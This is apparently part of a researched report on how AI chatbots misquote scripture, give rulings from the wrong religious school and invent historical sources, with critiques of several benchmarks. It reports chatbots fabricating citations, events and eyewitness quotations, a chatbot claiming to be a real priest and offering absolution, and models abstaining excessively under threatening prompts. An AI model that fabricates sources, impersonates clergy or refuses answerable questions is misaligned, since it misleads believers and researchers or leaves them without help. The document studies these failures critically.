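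YouVersion does not appear to have published its method for these figures. The interview leaves out which models, verses and translations were tested, how many trials were run and who marked the answers. Gruenewald acknowledged that some of the errors involve commas or small changes of wording, and he counts them because he considers every word and punctuation mark in a translation meaningful. If a model recites 100 verses, with misplaced commas in ten and wrong words in another five, its error rate is 15% by his standard and 5% if punctuation is ignored. Without a breakdown of the errors, a 15% rate could mean that a model makes mostly minor slips or that it often changes the meaning.

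The figures have since been repeated without that qualification. Israel365 News' *YouVersion CEO* (2026) calls them "damning" and cites the commandment in Deuteronomy 4:2 not to add to God's word, in a passage that does not distinguish invented verses from altered punctuation. A believer may reasonably object to both, but a missing comma does not add to scripture as an invented verse does.

According to the summary of Christianity Today's *YouVersion’s Biggest Problem Is Claude, ChatGPT Misquoting the Bible* (2026), Gruenewald was warning by November 2026 that chatbots could undo the work of Bible translators for a generation. A German account of the interview, *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?* (2026), reports that YouVersion is working with developers and AI companies on benchmarks for quotation accuracy, which could eventually supply the missing method. Meanwhile, the app has no open-ended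 chatbot. YouVersion built a prototype several years ago but was not convinced it was reliable. The app does use AI to search for passages, for example on grief, but then displays the Bible text itself, so the model cannot misquote it.

Results were better in the blogger's Bible-recall test of December 2024, where the large models did well. According to Best of AI, medium-sized models kept the sense of a verse but sometimes paraphrased it or combined translations. The blogger still recommended an actual Bible to anyone who needs the exact text.

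The blogger and YouVersion probably got different results because they used different verses or standards, not because the best models became worse at reciting the Bible between 2024 and 2026. John 3:16 appears on many websites, so a model can recite it perfectly and still make mistakes in a list of clans from Numbers. A test of popular verses will therefore produce much better results than a random sample of the whole Bible.

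None of these figures is for a named flagship model of 2026. Two benchmarks from that year cover many recent models, but their scope is broader than verbatim quotation, so a model could do well on either and still misquote a psalm. *Benchmark Chrétien de l’IA 2026* (Graham and Noble, 2026) assesses 46 models on theological reliability, ethics, emotional attachment and knowledge of the Bible. The AllFaith Benchmark, described in Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*, examines how 14 models, including Claude 4.7 and Gemini 3.1, engage with different religions.

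The Thai legal results give some reason to expect that the strongest models now invent few verse references, because scripture, like a legal code, is a fixed set of numbered passages. They give much less reason to expect these models to quote verses exactly, since a correct legal citation needs only a name and a number, while a verse can require fifty words in the right order.

### When a comma or a vowel mark counts as an error

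Arabic is usually written without most of its vowel marks, and readers supply them from context. The IslamicEval graders therefore accepted quotations with some or all of the marks missing, but failed any quotation with a wrong mark, which can change the meaning.

Quran 9:3 is the classic example of a verse whose meaning changes with a vowel error. In the correct reading, God is free of obligation to the idolaters, and so is his Messenger (*rasūluhu*). If the ending changes to *rasūlihi*, God is free of obligation to both the idolaters and the Messenger. According to Muslim tradition, the seventh-century grammarian Abu al-Aswad al-Du'ali heard someone make this mistake and began marking the vowels in the text.

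The IslamicEval rule against incomplete verses is harder to defend as a general standard. Preachers and scholars often quote part of a long verse, and Quran 2:282, on recording debts, fills a whole page in many editions. Some omissions do reverse the meaning. For example, "Do not approach prayer" comes from Quran 4:43, which continues "while you are intoxicated". But a complete verse can also mislead. "So woe to those who pray" is the whole of Quran 107:4, and only the next verse explains that it means people who are heedless of their prayer. The rule would reject the first quotation and accept the second, although readers need the words that follow in both cases.

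English punctuation poses a similar problem. Dropping the comma after "For God so loved the world" in the King James Version of John 3:16 makes no important difference, but moving the comma before "To day" in Luke 23:43 can change the doctrine a reader takes from the verse. There, Jesus tells the man crucified beside him, "Verily I say unto thee, To day shalt thou be with me in paradise." The Jehovah's Witnesses' translation places the comma after "today", so that Jesus is speaking today and paradise may come later. This fits their teaching that the dead are unconscious until the resurrection. The earliest Greek manuscripts have little punctuation, so translators must decide where the comma goes.

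Gruenewald is therefore right that a comma can matter, but an error rate that counts all commas equally is hard to interpret. A grader could record separately whether each quotation matches the named edition exactly and whether any difference changes the meaning. Software can check for an exact match, but judging a change in meaning often requires someone who knows the text and the beliefs and practices that communities have based on it.

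### Which text to compare with

Even an exact comparison depends on the edition. Most copies of the King James Version sold today follow a 1769 revision, which differs from the 1611 first printing in spelling and punctuation. A model that reproduces the 1611 text faithfully would fail an exact comparison with a modern copy.

The Quran has several accepted readings, which differ mostly in vowels and pronunciation. In the reading of Hafs, the most widely printed, Quran 1:4 calls God the "owner" (*māliki*) of the Day of Judgement. In the reading of Warsh, common in North and West Africa, he is its "king" (*maliki*). A checker whose reference corpus contains only Hafs will report a genuine Warsh quotation as an error.

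The medieval scribes who fixed the text of the Hebrew Bible sometimes kept one form of a word on the page and put another in the margin, to be read aloud. At Isaiah 9:3 (9:2 in Hebrew numbering), the written form means "not" and the spoken form, which sounds the same, means "to it". The King James Version follows the written form and has "not increased the joy", while most modern translations follow the spoken form and say that God increased the people's joy. Although these renderings contradict each other, a model that gives either one is quoting a real Bible.

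The Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, usually has 700 verses. Some editions include an extra verse at the start of chapter 13, which raises the number of every later verse in that chapter by one. As with the Psalms, a verse number that looks wrong may come from another edition.

The first difficulty in checking a saying attributed to the Buddha is deciding which canon to search. A saying missing from the Pali canon, the scripture of Theravada Buddhists, may come from a Mahayana sutra that survives in Chinese or Tibetan. Mahayana Buddhists accept many of these sutras as the Buddha's teaching and Theravada Buddhists do not, so whether "the Buddha never said this" is true depends on which scriptures one accepts as well as on historical evidence.

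Popular English sayings also complicate detection, as they did with Fixler's line from Maimonides. "Three things cannot be long hidden: the sun, the moon, and the truth" circulates online as a saying of the Buddha. A short discourse in the Pali canon lists three things that shine openly: the moon, the sun, and the teaching and discipline proclaimed by the Buddha. A word-for-word search would find no match, which would suggest a fabrication. A specialist who knew the discourse would recognise a loose paraphrase that replaces a claim about the Buddha's own teaching with a general remark about truth.

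## Doctrines and rulings assigned to the wrong tradition

A chatbot can quote scripture correctly and still give a believer the ruling of a different school. Suppose a Muslim who follows the Hanafi school asks whether touching his wife breaks the ritual purity he needs for prayer. The chatbot accurately quotes "or you have touched women" from Quran 5:6 and tells him to wash again, which is the Shafi'i ruling. Hanafi jurists read "touched" as a euphemism for intercourse, so in his school an ordinary touch doesn't break ritual purity.

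Models can make the same mistake with Christian texts. In Matthew 16:18, Jesus tells Peter, "upon this rock I will build my church". A model that quotes this line and adds that Christians therefore regard Peter as the first pope has attributed the Catholic reading to all Christians. Many Protestants take the rock to be Peter's confession of faith, and Orthodox Christians honour Peter without accepting the pope's authority over the whole Church.

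Other answers add a condition that no jurist of the school laid down, or present one side of an old dispute as the rule. To catch these errors, the marker has to know what each school or church teaches and which one the user asked about, since searching the Quran or the Bible won't reveal them.

### Exact rules and general principles

*IslamicLegalBench* tests this knowledge across seven schools of Islamic law: the four main Sunni schools, the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shia Islam, and the small, literalist Zahiri school. Even specialists can misclassify a school. The paper's comparison with earlier tests lists three Shia schools, which implies that the Zahiri school is one of them, although historians class it as Sunni.

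A specialist in Islamic law read 38 books from the eighth century to the present and drew 271 questions and answers from them. The team turned these into 718 items in 13 tasks. The simplest ask who wrote a law manual or whether it covers a topic. Harder ones ask for the conditions of a valid contract, the reason behind a rule, or its application to a new case, such as selling a car the seller has not bought yet. Nine models available in 2025 answered in English without a search tool, once with worked examples and once without. OpenAI's o3 graded their answers against the reference answers.

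GPT-5 did best, with 67.65% correct and 21.25% hallucinated when it had worked examples. Llama 3.1 8B came last, with 30.96% correct. These figures average the 13 task scores with equal weight, so the five questions comparing schools count as much as the 267 on whether a book covers a topic. With every question weighted equally, GPT-5 got 553 of 718 right (77%), and o3 flagged 123 of its answers (17%) as hallucinations.

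GPT-5's 77% score probably overstates its ability. A model could apparently pass most of the 267 topic questions by always answering yes, since even Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of them right. Without those questions, GPT-5's score falls to 67%.

The table shows five of the 13 tasks, with worked examples in the prompt.

| Task | Questions | GPT-5 correct | GPT-5 hallucinated | Hallucinated, lowest to highest of nine models |
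|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a book covers a topic | 267 | 93.63% | 6.37% | 1.87% to 20.22% |
| Name another jurist the author mentions | 83 | 46.99% | 40.96% | 24.10% to 63.86% |
| List the conditions of a rule | 34 | 47.06% | 35.29% | 35.29% to 76.47% |
| Explain the reason for a rule | 63 | 77.78% | 15.87% | 11.11% to 50.79% |
| Connect a ruling to a legal maxim | 17 | 70.59% | 5.88% | 0% to 35.29% |

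Models did worst on questions asking for exact details from a particular book. They did much better at explaining why a rule exists, which the specialist had rated as harder. According to the paper, a model can discuss general principles, such as the ban on usury, without knowing what the book says, but it needs that knowledge to list six conditions.

The paper's main example uses the *Mukhtasar* of al-Quduri, an eleventh-century Hanafi manual. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained why the school forbids selling one debt for another. But when asked for Abu Hanifa's conditions for *salam* (a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods delivered later), it included the availability of the goods and the place of delivery. Neither condition is in the reference answer, and the paper calls both hallucinations.

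That verdict is doubtful, because both conditions have a basis in Hanafi law. Standard Hanafi manuals report that Abu Hanifa required the contract to name the place of delivery when the goods are costly to carry, while his students Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani disagreed. Hanafi jurists also require the goods to be on the market from the date of the contract until delivery. Claude may have added real rules, or the reference answer may have left them out. Either way, checking whether a condition appears in the reference answer is a poor test of whether a model made it up.

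The marking also treats additions differently in the two tasks. Claude received full marks for giving four reasons for the ban on selling debts, where the reference answer gave two, but its answer on *salam* was flagged for hallucination because it included two extra conditions. The marking may therefore explain some of the gap between lists and explanations, but probably not all of it, because the models also did badly at naming the jurists an author mentions, where most answers are short.

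### What the hallucination rate counts

The test counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination, so its rates include ordinary errors as well as inventions. A model that places a Hanafi book in the Maliki school, for example, has misattributed the book but hasn't invented anything. The paper is therefore wrong to conclude from a rate of about a third that a third of responses contain fabricated legal content.

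In the published results, o3 marked 81 of GPT-5's answers incorrect and flagged 123 as hallucinations. Comparing the two counts task by task shows that at least 45 of the flagged answers were partly correct but contained an invented or misattributed detail. The remaining flagged answers, at most 78, were incorrect and may or may not have contained such a detail. Between 6% and 17% of GPT-5's answers therefore contained an invented or misattributed detail.

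At least 22 of those 45 answers came from the task of naming another jurist. Such errors are hard to spot because the jurist is usually real and may well have held a view on the subject. To find the mistake, someone has to open the book and see whom the author mentions.

A Muslim who acts on a wrong ruling is misled whether the model invented it or took it from another school. The difference matters more to people trying to fix the problem, because a program can detect an invented book title by looking it up, but it can't detect a ruling from the wrong school unless it has data on which rulings each school holds.

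### False premises about books and schools

Of the 718 items, 51 contained a deliberate false premise. In one, the premise was that *Bada'i' al-Sana'i'*, a well-known Hanafi work, was a major Maliki work, and models had to explain how it exemplified Maliki methods. Weaker models supplied a Maliki analysis. In another, the premise was that a marriage needs four male witnesses, and models had to explain what happens if only three attend. The usual number is two, so a model that accepted the premise could tell a validly married couple that they were not married.

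When the prompt included worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 4 of the 51 premises, GPT-5 accepted 9 and Grok 4 accepted 13. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, accepted 44. The paper reports that six of the nine models accepted more than 40%, but its results show five.

The worked examples didn't help. On average, models accepted 37.25% of false premises without them and 40.74% with them. Grok 4 accounted for 7 of the 16 additional acceptances in 459 answers, so this is weak evidence that examples make models in general more likely to accept false premises.

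The paper also reports a strong negative correlation, $r = -0.87$, between accepting false premises and overall score. Part of this correlation is built in, because the 51 questions also count towards the overall score. Weaker models probably also accept more false premises because they lack the information to reject them.

### One question, four Sunni schools

In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) used a test called FiqhQA to check whether models can give the ruling of a named school. It has 120 questions, mostly on worship, with some on marriage and divorce. Each is asked in Arabic and English for all four Sunni schools, making 960 items. One question concerns the funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Muhammad is reported to have prayed this way for the Negus, the king of Abyssinia. The Hanafi and Maliki schools treat that as a privilege of the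 Prophet and do not prescribe the prayer, while the Shafi'i and Hanbali schools prescribe it.

The rulings came from the *Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia*, a standard modern reference work. The table shows the share of fully correct answers for the three best of the six models.

| Model | Language | Maliki | Hanafi | Shafi'i | Hanbali | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 37% | 56% | 41% | 49% | 46% |
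| GPT-4o | Arabic | 26% | 30% | 29% | 28% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 34% | 50% | 36% | 42% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Arabic | 17% | 31% | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Fanar | English | 35% | 35% | 42% | 35% | 37% |
| Fanar | Arabic | 23% | 31% | 28% | 29% | 28% |

In English, GPT-4o scored 19 points higher on the Hanafi school than on the Maliki. Atif and colleagues suspect that English websites carry more Hanafi rulings. Gemini's gap was 16 points, although they describe the gap as peculiar to GPT-4o. Better reference answers for the Hanafi school could also have contributed, because the researchers knew that school best and corrected several of its entries. Either way, a Maliki who asks GPT-4o about prayer is more likely than a Hanafi to get a wrong answer.

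The drop in Arabic is surprising because the texts are written in Arabic. For GPT-4o, most of the drop came from answers that were partly correct rather than fully wrong. Its partly correct answers rose from 38% in English to 53% in Arabic, while its fully wrong ones rose only from 17% to 19%. An answer could also be marked down to partly correct for adding relevant material that the question hadn't asked for, so some of the gap between languages may reflect longer or less focused answers. This explanation fits Gemma-2-9B less well, because its fully wrong answers rose from 38% to 58%.

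GPT-4o also drafted the test's questions and reference answers from the encyclopedia and graded every answer, including its own. People checked the drafts and a tenth of the grades, but GPT-4o's narrow lead is still less convincing than its pattern of errors.

Legal vocabulary caused another problem. In most schools *wajib* and *fard* both mean obligatory, but Hanafi jurists use *wajib* for a duty that rests on less certain evidence than a *fard*. They classify *witr*, a night prayer, as *wajib*, while the other three schools classify it as recommended. An English answer that *witr* is "obligatory" for Hanafis is roughly right but loses the distinction. Atif and colleagues acknowledge that their marking instructions did not account for such differences.

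### Knowing when not to answer

Atif and colleagues repeated a tenth of the questions and told the model to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". In Arabic, Gemini abstained on 90% of questions, answered about 9% correctly and got 1% wrong. GPT-4o never abstained in English, and got about 56% right and 45% wrong.

If each wrong answer lost 3 points, as in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, Gemini would gain about 6 points per hundred Arabic questions and GPT-4o would lose about 79 per hundred English questions. But a chatbot that refuses nine questions in ten is not very useful. Gemini had answered 26% of the Arabic questions fully correctly in the main test, so it also refused many questions it could have answered.

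A stricter prompt added that the user would be jailed and fined for mistakes. With this prompt, Fanar abstained on 84% of Arabic questions but only 4% of English ones, where it got 54% wrong. Its scores in the main test were 28% and 37%, so its knowledge of Islamic law can hardly differ enough between the two languages to explain this gap. How often it abstained evidently depended on the language as well as on its knowledge.

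In *IslamicLegalBench*, every model declined to answer fewer than 4% of questions on average across the 13 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained most, declining 26.5% of the questions about other jurists when given worked examples. It also had the lowest hallucination rate on that task, 24.1%.

### Vague sources in everyday answers

*AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (Akbar, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) found a different main problem in ordinary chatbot use. Participants in Australia and the United Kingdom chose their own chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek and Dola AI, and asked everyday questions such as what breaks ritual purity, whether music is allowed, and what to do after accidentally eating during a fast. The survey had 50 questions, but the conclusions are based on the 25 with complete responses.

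Akbar and colleagues rated it as common for chatbots to leave out hadith numbers, cite "scholars" without naming any, and blend the views of different schools. They rated references that might be invented as rare, but gave no counts for any of these problems. On a scale of 1 to 5, they scored the chatbots at about 4.4 for interpreting the Quran, 2.1 for legal reasoning and 2.3 for handling differences between schools.

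The question on music shows how a chatbot can present one side of a dispute as a settled ruling. Some answers described music as prohibited, some described it as allowed under conditions, and some drew on Sufi traditions that use it in worship. The conditional view was the most common, but DeepSeek's answers leaned towards prohibition and were worded with more certainty. A user who asked only DeepSeek could wrongly conclude that scholars agree, even if its answer relied only on real scholars.

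These findings look much milder than the hallucination rates in *IslamicLegalBench*, but the two studies used different kinds of requests. A chatbot asked to "Provide a Hadith about charity" can choose the best-known one, while a model asked for the conditions on a given page of al-Quduri has no such choice. The chatbots in the later study were also consumer products, and at least some of their answers came with web sources, while the models in *IslamicLegalBench* relied on their training alone.

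The studies also marked answers differently. o3 compared each answer with a reference and flagged material that the reference lacked. Akbar and colleagues rated answers for qualities such as complete citation and recognition of disagreement, but they don't mention specialists in Islamic law doing the rating. They also count vague citation as a kind of hallucination, though they concede that it isn't necessarily a factual one.

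Their low figure for fabrication may be an undercount. When a chatbot attributes a saying to *Sahih Muslim* without giving a hadith number, the marker can't tell whether the saying is real or invented without searching the collection. Similarly, "scholars disagree" is often true, but it gives readers no way to check who disagrees or what their own school holds.

The two results are compatible if models stay vague when they can but invent details when asked for them. Neither study tested this explanation by asking the same models both kinds of question. If it is correct, asking a chatbot to add exact references to a vague answer could make the answer less reliable, unless the chatbot looks the references up.

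### One reading given as Christianity's

The available tests for Christianity are smaller and report fewer details. Bible Society, a British charity, worked with theologians to put common biblical and theological questions to ChatGPT and four Bible chatbots (Bible GPT, Cross Talk, Biblia Chat and Bible Chat). According to Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots*, many answers were clear and kind in tone, but they often presented one interpretation as definitive, usually one close to American evangelicalism, and rarely mentioned sacramental or older traditional readings.

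A chatbot that answers "What is Communion?" by saying that the bread and wine are symbols would be presenting a belief of many evangelicals as if all Christians held it. Catholics believe that the bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ, and Lutherans and Orthodox Christians also believe that Christ's body is really present.

Bible Society may have measured its theologians' preference for variety rather than errors. Jonas Kurlberg, a researcher who took part, responds that users tend to assume AI is neutral and so have little reason to look for other views. Zoltán Schwáb, a biblical theologian, wants future tools to show a wider range of interpretations and help people go deeper into their own tradition.

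That is a reasonable standard for a question about what Christians believe, but an evangelical who chooses an evangelical app may not need to read a survey of other churches before getting an answer. Labelling the reading would be enough in that case. Christian Today gives no figures for how often each chatbot failed to do so. Bible Society is also developing its own AI Bible tool, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses in existing ones.

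### The Gospel Coalition's ranking

The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark* makes almost the opposite complaint. The Gospel Coalition is a US-based network of evangelical churches in the Reformed tradition. Seven scholars graded seven AI platforms' answers to seven popular search questions, including "Who is Jesus?", "Does God exist?" and "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost marks for setting out the views of several religions side by side. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 came first, Perplexity came second, and a Meta model, listed as Llama 3.7, came last.

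The marking scale shows that the "theological reliability" score largely measures agreement with a confession. A score of 65 or more broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, and a score of 80 or more reflects the organisation's own Foundation Documents and other historic Protestant statements of faith. An answer that states Catholic or Orthodox teaching perfectly could therefore still miss the top band.

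Some low-scoring answers contained little that was false. GPT-4o's answer on Jesus accurately described Christians' belief that he is the Son of God, most Muslims' belief that he was not crucified, and historians' general agreement that he existed and was crucified. The markers objected that such an answer makes Christianity look like one option among many, which is a complaint about emphasis.

Other answers were wrong whether or not the marker was religious, and whatever the religion. Llama often began its reply to "Was Jesus a real person?" by saying that historians still debate whether he existed. Nearly all specialists accept that he did. This error is the reverse of false consensus, because it presents a fringe doubt as a live scholarly dispute.

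The Gospel Coalition proposes that a chatbot answer a question about any religion from the consensus of that religion's adherents, then offer other perspectives. It says it doesn't want special treatment for Christianity. It asked its questions without added instructions because every platform could score 100 if told which creed to follow, and it wanted to see what an ordinary user gets.

The proposal works well for "What is the gospel?", which plainly asks about Christian teaching. It doesn't settle "Does God exist?", which isn't specific to one religion, or "Who is Jesus?", which Muslims can answer from the Quran. It also doesn't justify the threshold of 80, because Catholics are about half of the world's Christians, and a Christian consensus can't include Protestant doctrines that they reject.

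The two Christian tests are compatible, because a chatbot may hedge when asked whether God exists and still present an evangelical reading as the only one when asked what a passage means. The Gospel Coalition would mark down the first answer, and Bible Society would mark down the second.

### A virtual priest and a virtual Krishna

In April 2024, Catholic Answers, a Catholic organisation in California, launched a chatbot in the form of an animated priest called Father Justin. Reporters at Futurism, a technology news site, questioned it and found that it claimed to be a real priest living in Assisi and offered absolution after hearing a confession. It also told a user that a baby could be baptised in Gatorade. Within days, Catholic Answers removed the clerical dress and title and made the character a lay theologian called Justin.

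These were doctrinal errors, and a marker doesn't need to be Catholic to identify them. Under the Church's Code of Canon Law, baptism requires "true water" and only a priest can absolve sins in confession. Catholic theologians have argued about doubtful cases, such as weak tea and other liquids that are mostly water, but that debate doesn't permit anyone to choose a sports drink for baptism.

The Hindu chatbots are a harder case. In early 2023, Indian developers released several programs with names like GitaGPT, which answered questions in the voice of Krishna, the god who teaches in the Bhagavad Gita. Nadia Nooreyezdan reported for Rest of World in May 2023 that three of them said it was acceptable to kill someone if it was one's *dharma*, or duty.

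That answer has a basis in the text. The Gita opens on a battlefield, where the warrior Arjuna refuses to fight his own relatives and Krishna tells him that a righteous war is his duty. The nationalist leader Bal Gangadhar Tilak cited the Gita in 1897 to defend a famous political killing. Gandhi read the battle as a struggle within the soul and drew a lesson of non-violence from the same verses. A marker who automatically failed or passed every mention of justified killing would be ignoring one of these readings.

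The chatbots' answers were flawed whichever side was right. They turned advice to a warrior in a particular war into a general permission, which drops a condition that is in the text. They also answered as Krishna, presenting one interpretation as the word of God without mentioning that Hindus disagree about it. "Krishna tells Arjuna to fight, and Hindus disagree about what this means for others" would have been accurate under either reading, and much safer to tell a stranger who asks whether he may kill.

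## Invented sources, events and anachronisms in history

A marker can look up a Hanafi ruling in a law manual, but no single book contains everything historians know. Their evidence is spread across thousands of libraries and archives, so showing that a letter or massacre was invented can take days.

### Invented books, articles and archive references

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) keeps records of wars and prisoners going back to the nineteenth century. According to the ICRC's *Important notice*, chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Library Learning Space (2026) dates this warning to December 2025. The notice gives no examples, but Vergano, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, names two inventions that sound like things the Red Cross might run, the *Journal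 of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

Chatbots can decline to answer, so the notice overstates the problem when it says that they always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Gemini declined nine in ten Arabic questions on Islamic law when Atif and colleagues told it to admit any doubt. But a chatbot without access to the archive's catalogue can't determine whether a file exists, so the most it could honestly answer is "I don't know".

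A researcher who trusts a chatbot's archival reference and cannot find the file may conclude that the archive is hiding it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) denies withholding files in such cases and says that the citation may be incomplete or invented by a chatbot, or that another institution may hold the document. Finding the cause may require tracing the reference's administrative history, because a number that looks wrong could belong to an older filing system.

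Staff at the Library of Virginia estimate that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions they receive by email. Only some of these emails contain invented citations, because a person can also use ChatGPT to word a question about a real document. Sarah Falls, who heads researcher engagement there, told Vergano that "it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" than to deal with an invented publication. Librarians can look for a published article on its journal's contents page or in other libraries, but the only copy of an unpublished letter may be in a single box, and it may be misfiled.

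The library plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and disclose any that came from AI. It will probably also limit the time staff spend on verification. This limit seems unavoidable, but it could hurt researchers whose references are genuine but badly written, because these look much like invented ones at first sight.

The ICRC recommends its online catalogue and published scholarship as reliable places to find references. The scholarship will stay reliable only if authors check what they cite, because later historians have little reason to doubt an invented shelfmark once it appears in a monograph's footnote.

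### Invented events and testimony

In *AI and the Holocaust*, a report commissioned by UNESCO and the World Jewish Congress, Makhortykh (2024) describes how ChatGPT invented a "Holocaust by drowning", a series of campaigns in which the Nazis and their collaborators supposedly drowned Jews in rivers and lakes. No such campaigns took place. Makhortykh traces the invention to "Holocaust by bullets", a real term for the mass shootings in eastern Europe.

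ChatGPT fabricated the systematic campaign and its name, but similar events did happen, which makes its answers harder to mark. In August 1941, Heinrich Himmler ordered SS cavalry to drive Jewish women into the Pripet marshes, and one commander reported that the water was too shallow to drown them. In January 1942, Hungarian forces in Novi Sad shot Jews and Serbs and threw many of the bodies into the icy Danube. A marker who failed every answer that mentioned rivers or marshes would reject true statements.

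Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, invented quotations from eyewitnesses when users asked about less familiar massacres. Its account of the 1941 killings in Liubar, a small town in Ukraine, also repeated details from Babyn Yar, the ravine in Kyiv where German units shot more than 33,000 Jews in two days. As a result, Bard was wrong about how the victims in Liubar died and whether Ukrainian collaborators took part. Because the misattributed details are true of Babyn Yar, a reader who searched for them without the name of the town would find them confirmed.

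Makhortykh blames such errors partly on "data voids", subjects on which a system has too little information. The Liubar case also resembles the way Arabic models confuse similar Quranic phrases, except that it involves a famous event rather than a famous verse.

The chatbots' answers also varied with the language of the question. In a study of 74 prompts about the Holocaust in Ukraine, Bard declined to answer 1% of them in English and more than 30% in Russian. ChatGPT gave the most factually incorrect answers in Ukrainian. Makhortykh concludes that people who use certain languages are much more likely to receive false information. Of these results, only ChatGPT's errors support that conclusion, since a refusal doesn't give anyone false information. The UNESCO report documents invented events and quotations but doesn't count how often they occurred, and these chatbots date from 2023, so it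 doesn't show how common the problem is now.

Some programs are designed to invent testimony. In Historical Figures, an app that let users chat with simulated Nazis, the simulated Joseph Goebbels claimed that he had tried to prevent violence against Jews. The real Goebbels wrote in his diary on 27 March 1942 that about 60% of the Jews being deported in occupied Poland would have to be killed. Users who know that the conversations are fictional may still assume that they reflect Goebbels's actual views.

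*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent invention. The researchers asked for a museum label about a major industrial accident in the Soviet Union in 1957, meaning the Kyshtym disaster, in which a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals. A model instead described a dam that burst on 24 August 1957 and killed hundreds of people on the banks of the "Nyadverka River". The precise date makes the invented accident look researched. The request didn't name Kyshtym, so a different real accident could have been an acceptable answer.

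### Was it there at the time?

Anachronisms are easier to count than inventions, because a tester can ask whether a society had a particular thing at a particular time. In 2024, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues put such questions to seven models in *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. Maria del Rio-Chanona, who worked on the test, told TechCrunch in January 2025 that GPT-4 Turbo had placed scale armour in Egypt about 1,500 years before it arrived there.

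The questions come from Seshat, a databank that historians and research assistants have been building since 2011. The version used in the test has about 36,000 data points on more than 600 past societies, mostly from between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. Each data point records whether a trait, such as writing, was present in a society, and cites a publication or an expert.

Models had to choose one of four answers: present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. The two "inferred" answers are for traits without direct evidence. If nobody has found a written text from a kingdom, but its neighbours describe receiving letters from its king, a historian may infer that the kingdom had writing. The format therefore tests whether a model's answers reflect how firm the evidence is as well as what historians believe.

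The right answer is "present" for 47% of the data points, so a program that always gave that answer would get 47% right without knowing any history. To prevent this, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the four success rates:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\frac{c_k}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of questions whose right answer is $k$, and $c_k$ is how many of those the model got right. The program that always answers "present" scores 100% on one category and 0% on the other three, so its balanced accuracy is 25%, the same as random guessing.

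GPT-4 Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, 46.0%. The paper's running text gives 43.8%, probably left over from an earlier draft, since the abstract and the results table both have 46%. Other published figures differ because they measure different things. One version rescales the score so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect result gets 100, which turns 46.0% into $(46.0-25)/(100-25) = 28.0\%$. Another includes only the answers "present" and "absent", so guessing scores 50%.

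| Model | Four choices | Four choices, adjusted for guessing | Two choices | Two choices, adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.0% | 28.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% | 26.3% | 63.2% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40.8% | 21.1% | 62.6% | 25.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6% | 11.5% | 57.6% | 15.2% |

Removing the "inferred" answers doesn't improve GPT-4o's performance relative to guessing, and it worsens GPT-4 Turbo's. Judging the strength of the evidence therefore can't have been their main difficulty. They often gave wrong answers about whether the society had the trait. The scores don't show how many of these errors were anachronisms, because wrongly answering that a society lacked writing lowers the score as much as wrongly answering that it had writing.

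GPT-4 Turbo scored highest on Latin America (49.2%) and lowest on Oceania (38.0%). It scored 42.6% on sub-Saharan Africa and 44.4% on Europe, the latter slightly below its overall average. The low scores for Oceania and Africa may partly reflect the answer key, since Seshat's compilers worked mostly from English-language scholarship. Experts had also reviewed only 14,000 of the 36,000 data points, although the compilers expect such reviews to change fewer than 5% of the rest.

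GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3% on the period from 8000 to 6000 BCE but only 38.7% on the period from 1500 CE onwards, even though far more evidence survives from the later period. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models struggle with the complexity of recent history. Early societies may also be easier to guess, because a rough knowledge of Neolithic villages is enough to say that one had houses and no coins. By 1600, some states had printing presses and others did not, so a model has to know about the particular state.

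The paper concludes that the models fall short of expert knowledge, but no historians took the test for comparison. A specialist in the Inca would probably struggle with questions on Neolithic Anatolia. The tested models date from 2024 or earlier, and no results for the leading models of 2026 appear to have been published.

### The Polish school-leaving examination

*Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on an easier task, the official Polish history examinations for 2023 to 2025. Students take this exam, part of the *Matura*, at the end of secondary school. It combines short questions about texts, maps, pictures and tables with an essay. The models answered each question three times in Polish, and an experienced examiner checked the marks.

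Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.2%, while the average student scored 44.1%. Even the weakest model, GPT-4o, did as well as the top 6% of students. GPT-4o had scored only 44.7% on HiST-LLM a couple of years earlier, which shows how much estimates of a model's historical knowledge depend on the test. The exam papers and official answers are online, so the models may have trained on them.

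Almost all the models did better on world history than on Polish history. The gap was negligible for the top two and ranged from 2.3 to 10.8 percentage points for the other six. Grok 4, for instance, scored 97.6% on world history and 91.7% on Polish history. The largest differences between models were in the twentieth century and communist Poland.

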